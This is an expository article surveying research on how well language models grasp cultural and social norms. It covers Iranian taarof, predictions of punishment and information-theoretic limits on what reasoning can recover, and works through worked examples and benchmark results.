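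In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Cristina Bicchieri, tested six models on reactions to breaches of social norms. They took 450 breaches, such as wearing a friend's underwear, from a collection of everyday situations and asked 871 Americans how observers would react and how they should. The observer was a close friend or relative, a more distant acquaintance, or a stranger.

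People expected the reaction to depend heavily on how close the relationship was. Doing nothing made up 22% of the expected reactions from close friends and family, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. Confrontation fell from 35% for close friends and family to 8% for strangers. Strangers may disapprove just as much, but they have little standing to interfere.

The models predicted far more punishment than people did, particularly gossip and verbal confrontation, although the commercial models tended to predict that an observer who was a stranger would do nothing. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip to confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint. The models also left out most of the shame and guilt that people expect someone to feel when a relative misbehaves. One of the six models, GPT-5.2, ran with its reasoning set high, so extended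 reasoning does not guarantee that a model will avoid this kind of mistake.

The human answers are also predictions. According to Rai and colleagues, people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, which would put the models' predictions even further from how people actually react. Each scenario had only a handful of raters, who agreed only moderately, so the overall lean towards punishment is more reliable than the result for any single scenario.

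### A harder test of norms

*ZenGen* (2026) introduces SoMBench, a broad test of social understanding with 3,481 questions about 284 shared scenarios, covering beliefs, negotiation, deception and norms. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 20 models, with 72.08%. The models averaged 52.3% on recognising which norm applies and 54.9% on detecting breaches. The breach questions require a model to tell a moral wrong from a lapse in convention, and a typical expected error is to treat a lapse in convention as a moral wrong. Such an error would fit the harshness that Rai and colleagues found.

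These scores look much worse than the ones for American norms, but the test's designers deliberately made it hard. About half of the questions are rewritten versions, and the selection favoured versions that models had got wrong. Psychology students checked every question, answering it themselves before they saw the official answer, but *ZenGen* gives no score for people on the test, so we can't tell from these figures whether 72% is below the human level.

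Models averaged 94.47% when they had to choose the single best answer and 55.60% when they had to mark every correct one. Scoring explains part of the gap, since one wrong mark fails the whole question. But the gap also suggests that models often find one sensible reading of a situation and miss others that are equally true. Real encounters tend to have several true readings. The driver, for example, can be generous, expect payment and be in a hurry at the same time.

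### Why the knowledge runs out

Eriksson and colleagues say they can't tell whether their models lacked information about other societies or failed to use it. But the gaps suggest four likely causes, which often overlap.

Language models may know less about groups that little text describes. All four models in the 90-society study made smaller errors for more developed societies, which presumably produce more of the text that models learn from. But most of this pattern disappeared after the researchers controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied, which weakens the evidence. Asking in the local language raised the correlations by only 0.04 to 0.12. None of the models reproduced the real differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the question was in English or Arabic.

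Adding general text to the training data may not be enough either. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text, did no better at taarof in English than the original (40.7% compared with 41.7%). The models handled gifts best, possibly because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also calls for refusing a gift at first, which gives the models more examples to learn from.

The models in the 90-society study predicted fairly well in which countries people frown on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlations for these were 0.62 and 0.58, compared with 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Differences in how much there was to predict didn't explain this gap. All four models did better on behaviour that people call vulgar, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this is because people discuss such behaviour more openly in writing. The explanation is tentative because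 they tested only 15 behaviours. It makes sense, though, since travellers get warnings about kissing in public, while few people write down where chatting is slightly unwelcome.

The same cause could explain the harsh predictions about punishment. People post online about confronting someone, but hardly ever about seeing something rude and walking on. Rai and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that later training may reward models for taking a firm moral stance.

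Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) found in their report on the 90-society survey, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, that everyday norms have relaxed. Models learn from decades of writing, much of it from when norms were stricter. All four models rated the scenarios as less acceptable than respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points. Training on older text could explain this gap, but so could a general tendency to give cautious ratings, or a survey sample with many students in their twenties.

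**Norms of one team or family.** A group of friends may have an unspoken rule against posting bad news in the main chat, which a newcomer can learn only from how the others behave. *LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether models follow such norms in 38 group conversations. When models simply joined the chat, they followed the group's norm 33.2% of the time on average. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 47.4%.

When the prompt told the models to look out for the group's norms, the average rose to 46.1%. The hint didn't name the norm, so some models must have had enough information in the conversation to follow it but not used it without the hint. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 improved a lot, but for some other models the hint disrupted replies that had been fine without it.

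## Can thinking produce a norm that the model never learned?

In a group chat, a model that looks for the unspoken rule can find evidence of it in earlier messages. But when a custom appears in neither the model's training text nor the question, thinking can produce the right behaviour only if the custom follows from other things the model knows. Some customs do, at least in part. For the rest, there is a mathematical limit on what thinking can achieve.

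### Why thinking adds no information

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, work out this limit for what they call arbitrary facts. An arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, is the answer to a question with a finite list of possible answers, all equally likely to someone who has only the question. The answers to other questions give no clue to it.

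The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while thinking, and *R* its final reply. Training may have left some information about *A* in *M*. The model produces *T* from its parameters and the question alone, and *R* from *T*. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

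*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*),

where *I* is the mutual information between two things for someone who already has the question. In words, processing something can't make it more informative about the world than it already was. The final reply therefore can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model held before it started thinking.

To see why, imagine two versions of Iran. In one, a guest accepts tea on the third offer, and in the other she accepts on the second. If no training text reflected this difference, training would produce the same model in both countries. The model would write the same kinds of reasoning trace and reach the same conclusions, so any answer about when to accept the tea that was right in one Iran would be wrong in the other.

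The theorem also covers a model that answers many times and takes a vote, since every answer comes from the same parameters. It doesn't cover a model that searches the web or asks the user, because both can bring in new information.

### How many errors the limit implies

Fano's inequality converts a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. For *m* equally likely answers, the proof goes roughly like this:

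1. Someone who has only the question is uncertain about the answer by log₂ *m* bits.
2. The model's reply removes at most *I* bits of this, where *I* is now the information the model has stored about the answer. At least log₂ *m* − *I* bits remain.
3. The remaining uncertainty has two parts. One is whether the reply is right, which is at most 1 bit. The other is which answer is correct if the reply is wrong. This is at most log₂ *m* bits, and it only arises in the share *e* of cases where the reply is wrong.
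4. So log₂ *m* − *I* ≤ 1 + *e* log₂ *m*, which rearranges to *e* ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1)/log₂ *m*.

With 1,024 equally likely answers, log₂ *m* is 10. A model with no stored information must be wrong at least 1 − 1/10 = 90% of the time, however long it thinks. With 3 bits of stored information, it must be wrong at least 1 − 4/10 = 60% of the time.

These are minimums, and the model may do much worse. A blind guess among 1,024 answers is wrong 99.9% of the time. Three bits might only narrow the list to 128, and a model guessing among those would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

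For a yes/no question, *m* is 2 and log₂ *m* is 1, so even if the model has stored no information, Fano's lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 1/1 = 0. Many tests of social norms use yes/no questions about whether a behaviour is acceptable, so the bound doesn't limit how well a model can do on them.

The data-processing inequality still applies to yes/no questions. If the model has no information about the answer and both answers are equally likely, it will be right half the time on average, with or without thinking. If one answer is more common, the model can do better without knowing any particular norm. For example, if people find 80% of the behaviours in a test acceptable, a model that always answers "acceptable" will score 80%. Zhao and colleagues give a weaker version of the bound for such cases, *e* ≥ (*H* − *I* − 1)/log₂ *m*, where *H* is the uncertainty left after learning how common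 each answer is.

### Information that takes work to use

People often learn new things by thinking, which the theorem may seem to rule out. Mathematicians, for instance, derive results from axioms without new data.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else, they are nearly useless until someone decrypts them. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information by how much a message improves the predictions of an observer with limited methods. Computation can increase usable information, although it can't increase the total.

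*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) has a simpler example, a long list of 0s with a single 1 in it. The list determines where the 1 is, but someone who has time to read only a tenth of the list probably won't find it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point to AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules alone to play board games better than any human. The winning strategies follow from the rules, though finding them takes an enormous amount of computation. The etiquette of a game doesn't follow from its rules, so AlphaZero could not have discovered by playing chess against itself, however long it played, that players shake hands before they start.

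A model can therefore find a winning strategy with enough compute, because the rules determine the answer, but it can't learn about the handshake without more information.

Zhao and colleagues illustrated the contrast by testing GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The answers are hard-to-find facts, such as the title of a 1980s animated film identified only by clues about the author of an article on it. When the model could use a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without the tool, its accuracy stayed the same even when it wrote nearly 20 times as much reasoning, and it gave more wrong answers instead of abstaining.

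This result comes from one model on one set of factual questions. With the search tool, a model that thinks for longer can also search more, so some of the gain probably came from finding more evidence rather than using it better. But the lack of improvement without the tool is what we would expect from the theorem if the model had never stored the facts.

### Arbitrary and derivable norms

The more norms resemble a stranger's birthday, the more this limit matters for manners. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) divides rules into important ones and "silly" ones. Following an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people. Following a silly rule, such as a dress code, leaves nobody else materially better off, though the rule may still mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

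The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill, and keep finished arrows warm. On nine hunting trips they used only nine of the 402 arrows they carried, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI system that reasoned about what makes an arrow fly would probably leave the feathers unsmoked and make far fewer arrows, which would break the group's norms. One Awá man makes his arrows differently, much longer and with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

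Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to suggest why groups keep silly rules. Members gain from belonging only if enough of the others are willing to punish people who break the important rules. Silly rules give everyone more chances to see who is willing. In the simulation, groups with many silly rules were better at surviving false signs that enforcement had collapsed, and they broke up sooner when it had. This worked only if maintaining the silly rules was a small burden, because a heavy one destroyed the group. The simulated people were very simple, so this is a possible explanation and doesn't show how any real norm developed.

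If this idea is roughly right, arbitrary-looking customs are a normal part of social life. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), a later paper on the same idea, describes such rules as ubiquitous. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) note that a group can sustain almost any rule by enforcing it. They test language models on norms they invented, including one that replaces the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer could learn this norm by watching the group, but nobody would arrive at it by reflection.

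A rule is "silly" if it doesn't directly benefit anyone. Whether thinking can produce a norm depends instead on whether the norm is derivable, meaning that someone could work it out from general principles and the facts of the situation. A norm that can't be worked out this way is arbitrary. Most silly rules are arbitrary, but important rules can be too. Driving on the left saves lives in Britain, but thinking about road safety wouldn't reveal that the British chose the left.

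Many customs are a mixture. In the taxi, the payment is derivable, but the driver's polite refusal of it is arbitrary.

Norms are also more related to one another than birthdays are. If people in a country initially refuse gifts, they are probably more likely than people elsewhere to initially refuse tea. Where norms are related like this, a model can use one as evidence about another. Zhao and colleagues' definition of an arbitrary fact excludes such relationships, so it describes the worst case.

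### Reaching an answer through pieces

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain how a model can reach an answer it never learned directly. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's pages on countries name the capital, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes that France's capital is Paris can then use what it learned about Paris's climate.

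In general, suppose a model has often seen *A* with *B*, and *B* with *C*, but hardly ever *A* with *C*. It can estimate the probability of *C* given *A* by adding up the routes through each possible value of *B*:

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) P(*B* | *A*).

This is valid if *A* makes no further difference to *C* once *B* is known.

The taxi example shows how this might work, using invented numbers. *A* is the fact that an Iranian driver has waved away the fare, *B* is whether his offer is token, and *C* is that the passenger should insist on paying. Suppose the model has learned from writing about Iran that 90% of such offers are token. From writing about manners in many countries, it has learned that people should turn down 95% of token offers and 20% of sincere ones. The probability that she should insist is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. The model can therefore assign a fairly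 high probability to the right answer even if its training data contained nothing about taxis in Iran.

The example also shows where chaining can fail. Recognizing that an offer is a token one isn't enough to determine the right reply, because the rule for tea differs from the rule for taxis. A model that used the same rule for both would get one wrong.

Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on artificial data from networks of 100 variables that influenced one another. Each training sample included only some of the variables. The researchers kept certain pairs from ever appearing together, then had the models predict one variable in such a pair from the other. When the samples had consisted of variables close together in the network, models predicted much more accurately if they first wrote out the values of some variables in between. Writing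 out irrelevant variables didn't help. The extra steps also made little difference for models trained on samples that each included nearly all the variables.

When the samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the models had no reliable steps to chain, and their predictions drifted towards the overall frequency of the answer, whatever the question. A language model that did this in the taxi would say thank you, because that is what people usually do when someone offers them something for free.

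Writing out the steps can make a large difference. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers gave four language models extra training on invented facts, and the models learned each fact perfectly. They combined two separately learned facts well when they reasoned in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

None of this breaks the data-processing inequality, because the pieces already contained the information about the answer. These were compute-limited cases.

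### Tests that mix both kinds of norm

A real test of manners will contain both derivable and arbitrary norms. Suppose all its questions are yes/no, and a model can reach 80% accuracy on 70% of them by reasoning from general principles. The other 30% depend on arbitrary norms, so a model that knows nothing about the group can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Its highest expected score from reasoning is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

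Thinking might greatly improve the score of a model that had answered carelessly, but only to around 71%. Flawless reasoning about the derivable norms would raise the ceiling to 85%, and the last 15 points would require information about the group. Someone who saw a score of 71% might also conclude that the model had a moderate amount of information about the culture, when in this example it had none specific to that culture.

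The coin flip is a generous assumption because some local norms are exceptions to a general principle, and a model that reasons from the principle will get these wrong more often than a coin flip would. Suppose a share *x* of the norms in a test are exceptions, and the model follows the principle in a share *r* of its answers. Its accuracy is (1 − *x*)*r* + *x*(1 − *r*).

| Share of exceptions | Follows the principle 90% of the time | Always follows the principle |
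|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 42% | 40% |

In the last row, the model scores below chance, and reasoning more consistently lowers its score further. Exceptions are presumably a minority in everyday life, or nobody would have come to believe in the principle. But people who write tests of cultural knowledge tend to look for customs that surprise outsiders, so their tests may contain many exceptions. If a model's score drops when it thinks, it may therefore have reasoned well from a principle that doesn't hold in the country the questions are about.

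### What general politeness yields in Iran

The linguist Geoffrey Leech summed up much of politeness in six maxims. Three of them are generosity (playing down any benefit to oneself), modesty (playing down praise of oneself) and agreement (avoiding disagreement). A model trained on a wide range of text will have learned something like these maxims even if none of that text was about Iran.

In the taxi example, the maxims of generosity and agreement conflict. Under the generosity maxim, the passenger should turn down the free ride, but under the agreement maxim, she should go along with what the driver said. A model can write a sensible reasoning trace for either reply. Cultures apply such maxims differently, and the maxims don't describe those differences.

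The table compares general politeness with Iranian expectations. The first four situations come from Gohari Sadr and colleagues, and the middle column is a rough guess at what a thoughtful outsider would conclude.

| Situation in Iran | Where general politeness leads | What Iranians expect |
|---|---|---|
| A professor offers a student the better chair | Leave it for the professor | Leave it for the professor |
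| An opponent praises a footballer's winning goal | Play it down, or thank him warmly | Play it down |
| A friend offers to mind a child while the parent's hands are full | Accept gratefully | Decline at first |
| A host insists that a full guest try a chocolate, after she has refused twice | Refuse again | Accept, even if she doesn't mean to eat it |
| A host offers tea | Accept or decline, as one likes | Decline, and accept on the third offer |

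Anyone who knows that Iranians defer to seniority can work out that they should decline the professor's chair. Before its extra training, Llama 3 still thanked the professor and took the seat, so missing information can't explain every failure. Compliments and requests were among the hardest topics for the models. With compliments, modesty competes with simply saying thank you, and with requests, Iranians expect more indirectness.

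The child and the chocolate are exceptions to principles that work well elsewhere. One non-Iranian participant answered the host with "Excuse me? I said no!", applying the good rule that people should respect a refusal. Participants like this one probably give the best available estimate of how well general politeness works in these scenarios. They presumably knew how to be polite in their own countries, but they answered correctly in fewer than half of the scenarios that called for taarof, though nobody asked them to reason at length.

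The taxi case is easier to reason about than most of the others because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Insisting on paying when the offer is sincere causes a little awkwardness at worst, while accepting a token offer leaves the driver without his fare. A model with no knowledge of taarof could infer this from the facts that free taxi rides are rare and drivers live on fares. It could then conclude that the passenger should insist on paying, even if it estimated a 50% chance that the offer was sincere.

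The model couldn't work out in the same way how long she should insist before taking the driver at his word. The argument doesn't help with the cup of tea either, because so little depends on whether the guest accepts it on the second offer or the third.

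## Can thinking recover knowledge that the model holds but does not use?

GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 scored much higher on taarof in Persian than in English, which suggests that they had knowledge they weren't using in English. Thinking for longer might have helped them recall some of it. However, the most careful measurements of this effect concern encyclopedic facts, such as where a band played its first gig, and the effect may be different for norms.

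### Empty shelves and lost keys

Suppose a model can't name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (it was Oasis). It may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and be unable to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compare the first problem to an empty shelf and the second to a lost key. An ordinary accuracy score counts both as the same error, so they tested each fact in two ways:

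1. Encoding. The model receives the Wikipedia passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer, and has to complete it. In a second version, a question replaces the last sentence. Thinking is off. The fact counts as encoded if the model usually gets either version right over eight attempts.
2. Recall. The model receives four questions without the passage. Two give the band and ask for the club, and two give the club and ask for the band. The model knows the fact only if it usually gets all four right. It takes this test once with thinking off and once with thinking on.

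The passage recreates the conditions in which the model probably learned the fact. A model that fails even with this help probably doesn't hold the fact.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of them, but failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts without thinking and 11% to 12% with it.

Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. But without thinking it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the article gave the information. This didn't happen with multiple-choice versions, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

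In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It produced at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, some of them presumably by inference or lucky guessing. This is roughly what we'd expect if thinking can't add information to a model.

The two tests aren't equally strict. A fact counts as encoded after one success out of two, but counts as known only after four out of four, so some of the lost keys result from the definitions. This affects the recovery rate less, because the models took the same recall test with thinking on and off.

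### What a reasoning trace does for recall

Remembering where Oasis first played doesn't require working anything out, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in four steps.

The researchers sampled 100 answers per question from each of three models with thinking switched on, and another 100 with it off. They then calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. The advantage of thinking persisted and often widened as *k* grew. If thinking only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk, because the models would eventually have given the same answers without it. Thinking had therefore brought up answers that the models almost never gave otherwise. Questions that needed several steps, of which there were fewer than 100, gained no more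 than simple ones.

The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, the model's accuracy rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with the filler. On an easier set, it rose from 0.457 to 0.554. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra computation must have mattered. The benefit peaked at around 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler and then declined.

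Next, the researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled in its trace. They removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, then showed the rest to the same model with thinking off. This short list recovered most of the gain in pass@*k* and worked considerably better than filler of similar length. In one example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it named the wrong man, but it answered correctly when given a list of the first nine kings.

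Finally, a model with web search checked the facts in every trace. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. The difference remained, though it was apparently smaller.

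Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts account for most of the benefit, which seems right when the model has many attempts. On a single attempt, however, ordinary thinking scored about 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and the filler scored 26.2%, so the extra computation may account for most of the gain.

In the taxi example, a trace that mentions Iranian shopkeepers who wave away payment could help the model recall what passengers do. But if the model invents a fact, such as that Iranian drivers traditionally give foreigners free rides, it will probably accept the offer. Using a simulation, the researchers estimated that keeping only traces whose recalled facts were all true would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Someone would first have to check those facts, and it's harder to look up whether a driver means his offer than to look up a fact about a king.

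### Training a model to search its memory

Training on mathematics and programming may not teach reasoning models to search their memory well. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to trivia questions raised the scores of four reasoning models by 0.8 points on average. The same instruction lowered three of the four models' scores in mathematics, where they presumably already reasoned as well as they could.

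Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, by reinforcement learning on trivia questions. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so the model could reason in any way that worked. Its score on new questions from the same collection rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It gained 4.2 points on questions that people had typed into Google, but only 0.6 points on SimpleQA, a gain that could be chance. A model of this size probably never stored most of SimpleQA's obscure facts.

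The new reasoning wasn't visibly better. The average trace on trivia questions grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the model often reached the right answer sooner. For example, before the training it had attributed Kipling's *Plain Tales from the Hills* to "Abdul Hamid" and repeated the name until it seemed settled, but afterwards it just gave Kipling's name.

Much of this improvement may not depend on reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used similar training on models that had to answer immediately, and accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. Before the training, the models could usually produce the newly correct answers at least once in 256 attempts, and the training made those answers come up first. The training had no such effect on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely produced a correct answer before.

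Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, separated recall from reasoning more cleanly. They gave a model a question with a few related facts that weren't enough to answer it, and trained it to write down the missing links. A second model with fixed parameters then answered the question using those links, and they rewarded the first model when the answer was right. According to an automatic check, more than half of the links were facts that the first model couldn't produce when asked directly.

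A developer could try the same training on manners, given enough situations with agreed answers. It should help most with norms that the model already follows sometimes. If a model has never insisted on paying the driver, the training has no correct answer to reward.

### Why longer thinking soon stops helping

Zhao and colleagues found that more thinking doesn't reliably improve factual accuracy. This seems to conflict with the evidence above, but the conflict mostly disappears if we distinguish turning thinking on from making it longer. Their main experiments varied the length of thinking in 14 models with thinking already on. In an appendix, they also compared some of these models with thinking off or nearly off to the same models with a little thinking. FRAMES is a set of questions that often require combining several facts.

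| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 14.6% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 50.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.6% | 18.3% |

GPT-5's gains are partly due to answering more often. With almost no thinking, it declined to answer over half of the SimpleQA questions and three quarters of the FRAMES ones. Thinking also made it more accurate when it did answer, raising the share of attempted SimpleQA questions it got right from about 45% with almost no thinking to 74% with some.

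Thinking for longer added little after that. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES from low to medium effort, and nothing more at high effort. The Gemini 2.5 models kept improving for a while as their reasoning limits rose, but mainly because the smallest limits had cut them off mid-reasoning.

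The most likely explanation is that a stored fact usually comes up early in the reasoning or not at all. GPT-5 made its large gain on SimpleQA with an average of 477 tokens. Qwen3-14B gained nothing on SimpleQA but did much better on FRAMES, which we would expect if it lacked the facts for SimpleQA but had many of the pieces needed to answer FRAMES questions. So a few hundred words of reasoning about the taxi may help, but several thousand more would probably add little.

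### Do norms behave like encyclopedic facts?

Norms look like good candidates for recovery in two respects. First, reference works usually name taarof and then describe it, so a request to define it follows the order in which the model learned about it. The taxi ride reverses this order, because it presents the behaviour and the model has to identify the custom. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, thinking helped more with reversed questions than with direct ones, at least for GPT-5. Second, thinking helped more with rare facts than with common ones, and the customs of groups that few people write about are rare in the training text.

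But a quiz question, unlike the driver's offer, makes it obvious that there is something to remember. If a model can't recall the king of Nepal, its reasoning is at least directed at finding a name. When it fails to recall taarof, thanking the driver seems like a good enough answer, and the whole trace may go to deciding how warmly to say it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that some models recognise a taboo when asked about it but still break it when the question only implies it.

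Recalling related knowledge may also help less with norms than with facts. Listing the first nine kings of Nepal helps a model recall the tenth, but applying the Iranian rule for tea in a taxi gives the wrong answer.

It is harder to test whether a model has encoded a norm, because a norm is spread over thousands of scenes and has no single passage for the model to complete. Still, there is some evidence that models hold knowledge of norms that they don't use. *The Culture Within* (2026) describes an experiment on questions that two models had got wrong when told only the country. When the prompt also stated a norm that contradicted the country's real one, the models answered about 7% of these questions correctly. When the researchers erased the false norm's effect at an early stage inside the network, this rose to about 29%. Some of those answers may have been luck, but a wrong answer about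 a country's norms evidently doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

Results from the survey of 90 societies are more mixed. The models underestimated how much societies differ, and asking in the local language removed 22% to 69% of that shortfall. To see whether the extra differences were real, Eriksson and colleagues asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Compared with asking in English, the added variation matched the survey better for two models but not for the other two, so changing the language can apparently make a model's answers more varied without making them more accurate.

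### Reasoning in the language of the culture

If the language of a question can bring up knowledge, the language of the reasoning might too. Most reasoning models think mostly in English or Chinese, whatever the topic. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose whether to reason in English or in a language tied to the culture in question. They first taught each model to reason in 30 languages, using its own translations of its reasoning traces. They then had it answer questions about culture after reasoning in each of the two languages. A second model judged which answer better reflected the relevant cultural knowledge, and they trained the original model on the traces that led to the better answers.

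The retrained models recalled fewer cultural facts per trace, but a larger share of them were true. In the smallest version of Qwen3, the number of facts fell from 3.4 to 2.7, and the share that was correct rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. In the middle-sized version, the number fell from 3.4 to 2.8, and the correct share rose from 49.1% to 55.3%. If false facts in a trace lead to false answers, as Gekhman and colleagues found, the higher share of correct facts should make the models' answers more accurate.

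Thinking helped a little. The table shows accuracy on CulturalBench, a set of 1,696 questions in English about 45 countries and regions.

| Model | Original, thinking off | Original, thinking on | Retrained, thinking off | Retrained, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8% | 70.9% | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.5% | 78.2% | 76.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

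Ordinary thinking added only two to three points for the original models. It slightly lowered the scores of the two smaller models on a second test, about food customs. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, it added 4.6 points on CulturalBench and 6.0 on the food test. These gains are much smaller than GPT-5's on SimpleQA, though the models and questions differ.

The language of reasoning may not explain all of the further gain from retraining. Retraining used reasoning traces that had led to better answers about culture, which could have improved the models' recall in any language. The largest model improved more with thinking off than on, and the language it reasons in can't explain a gain in answers it gave without reasoning. The two smaller models improved almost entirely when thinking was on, which fits the explanation by Ye and colleagues much better.

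Other direct tests have been less encouraging. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026), a model trained to reason in Japanese did worse on tests of Japanese culture than the models it was compared with. *MET* (2026) reports that forcing a small Qwen3 model to reason in the user's language, without training it to do so, lowered its scores on moral questions involving culture by an average of 2.17. Both results might reflect weaker reasoning in those languages rather than worse recall. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, although they sometimes mistranslate the question when reasoning in English.

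The evidence is mixed on whether a culture's own language is the best way to reach what a model knows about it. *CulturALL* (2026) found that models did about 8% worse on a test of practical cultural tasks when the questions were in English instead of the local language. But *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), which extracted everyday cultural knowledge from models, found that they expressed it best in English. When its researchers added some of the extracted knowledge to test questions, the local-language versions helped most, by 1.2 points on average.

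The models that Ye and colleagues trained could switch languages when it seemed useful, whereas Jinnai's had to use Japanese throughout. This may partly explain why their results differ. In the Iranian taxi example, a model that reasons well in Persian might do best to think about the driver's words in Persian and the rest in English. The taarof test doesn't settle this because it changed only the language of the scenarios.

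## Do models judge cultural norms better when they reason?

To judge a situation by cultural norms, a model has to recall a norm, recognize that it applies, and often combine it with others. *CultureForest* (2026) tests this with 5,378 questions about everyday life in 53 countries and regions. Thinking made little difference to the scores, and the one leading model tested both with and without thinking scored slightly lower with it.

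### A greeting in Kabul

The researchers took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, the Australian reference site that published Evason's guide to Iranian etiquette. For each question, they chose three norms about the same country and topic, and GPT-4.1 wrote a scene based on them.

One scene is a family party in a private home in Kabul, to celebrate an engagement. A young Afghan man who has just come back from studying abroad sees a female cousin across the room. Some of the relatives around them know him well, and others have barely met him. How should he greet her? Three norms bear on the answer:

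- He should use his right hand, not his left, to gesture, touch people or offer things.
- Men and women should not show physical affection outside the home or among people they don't know well.
- Winking at someone of the opposite sex is extremely inappropriate.

The question offers four greetings. Three of them break exactly one norm each.

| Greeting | Norm it breaks |
|---|---|
| With a box in his right hand, he offers her his left to shake | Right hand |
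| He shakes her hand with his right, and briefly touches her shoulder | Physical contact |
| He smiles, raises his right hand and winks | Winking |
| He stops a little way off, puts his right hand on his chest and greets her with a smile | None |

The wrong greetings sound reasonable because the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite them. The model added friendly motives for breaking the norm, removed words such as "rude" that would have given the answer away, and filled the scenes with irrelevant detail. Three annotators then compared the options with the norms, and 97.7% of the questions matched the intended pattern exactly.

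Even so, the second greeting is debatable. The full text of the norm on physical contact allows friendly touches between relatives at home, and this party is in a home. The official answer seems to depend on counting the distant relatives as people he doesn't know well. A model could reason carefully, judge the touch on the shoulder acceptable, and be marked wrong.

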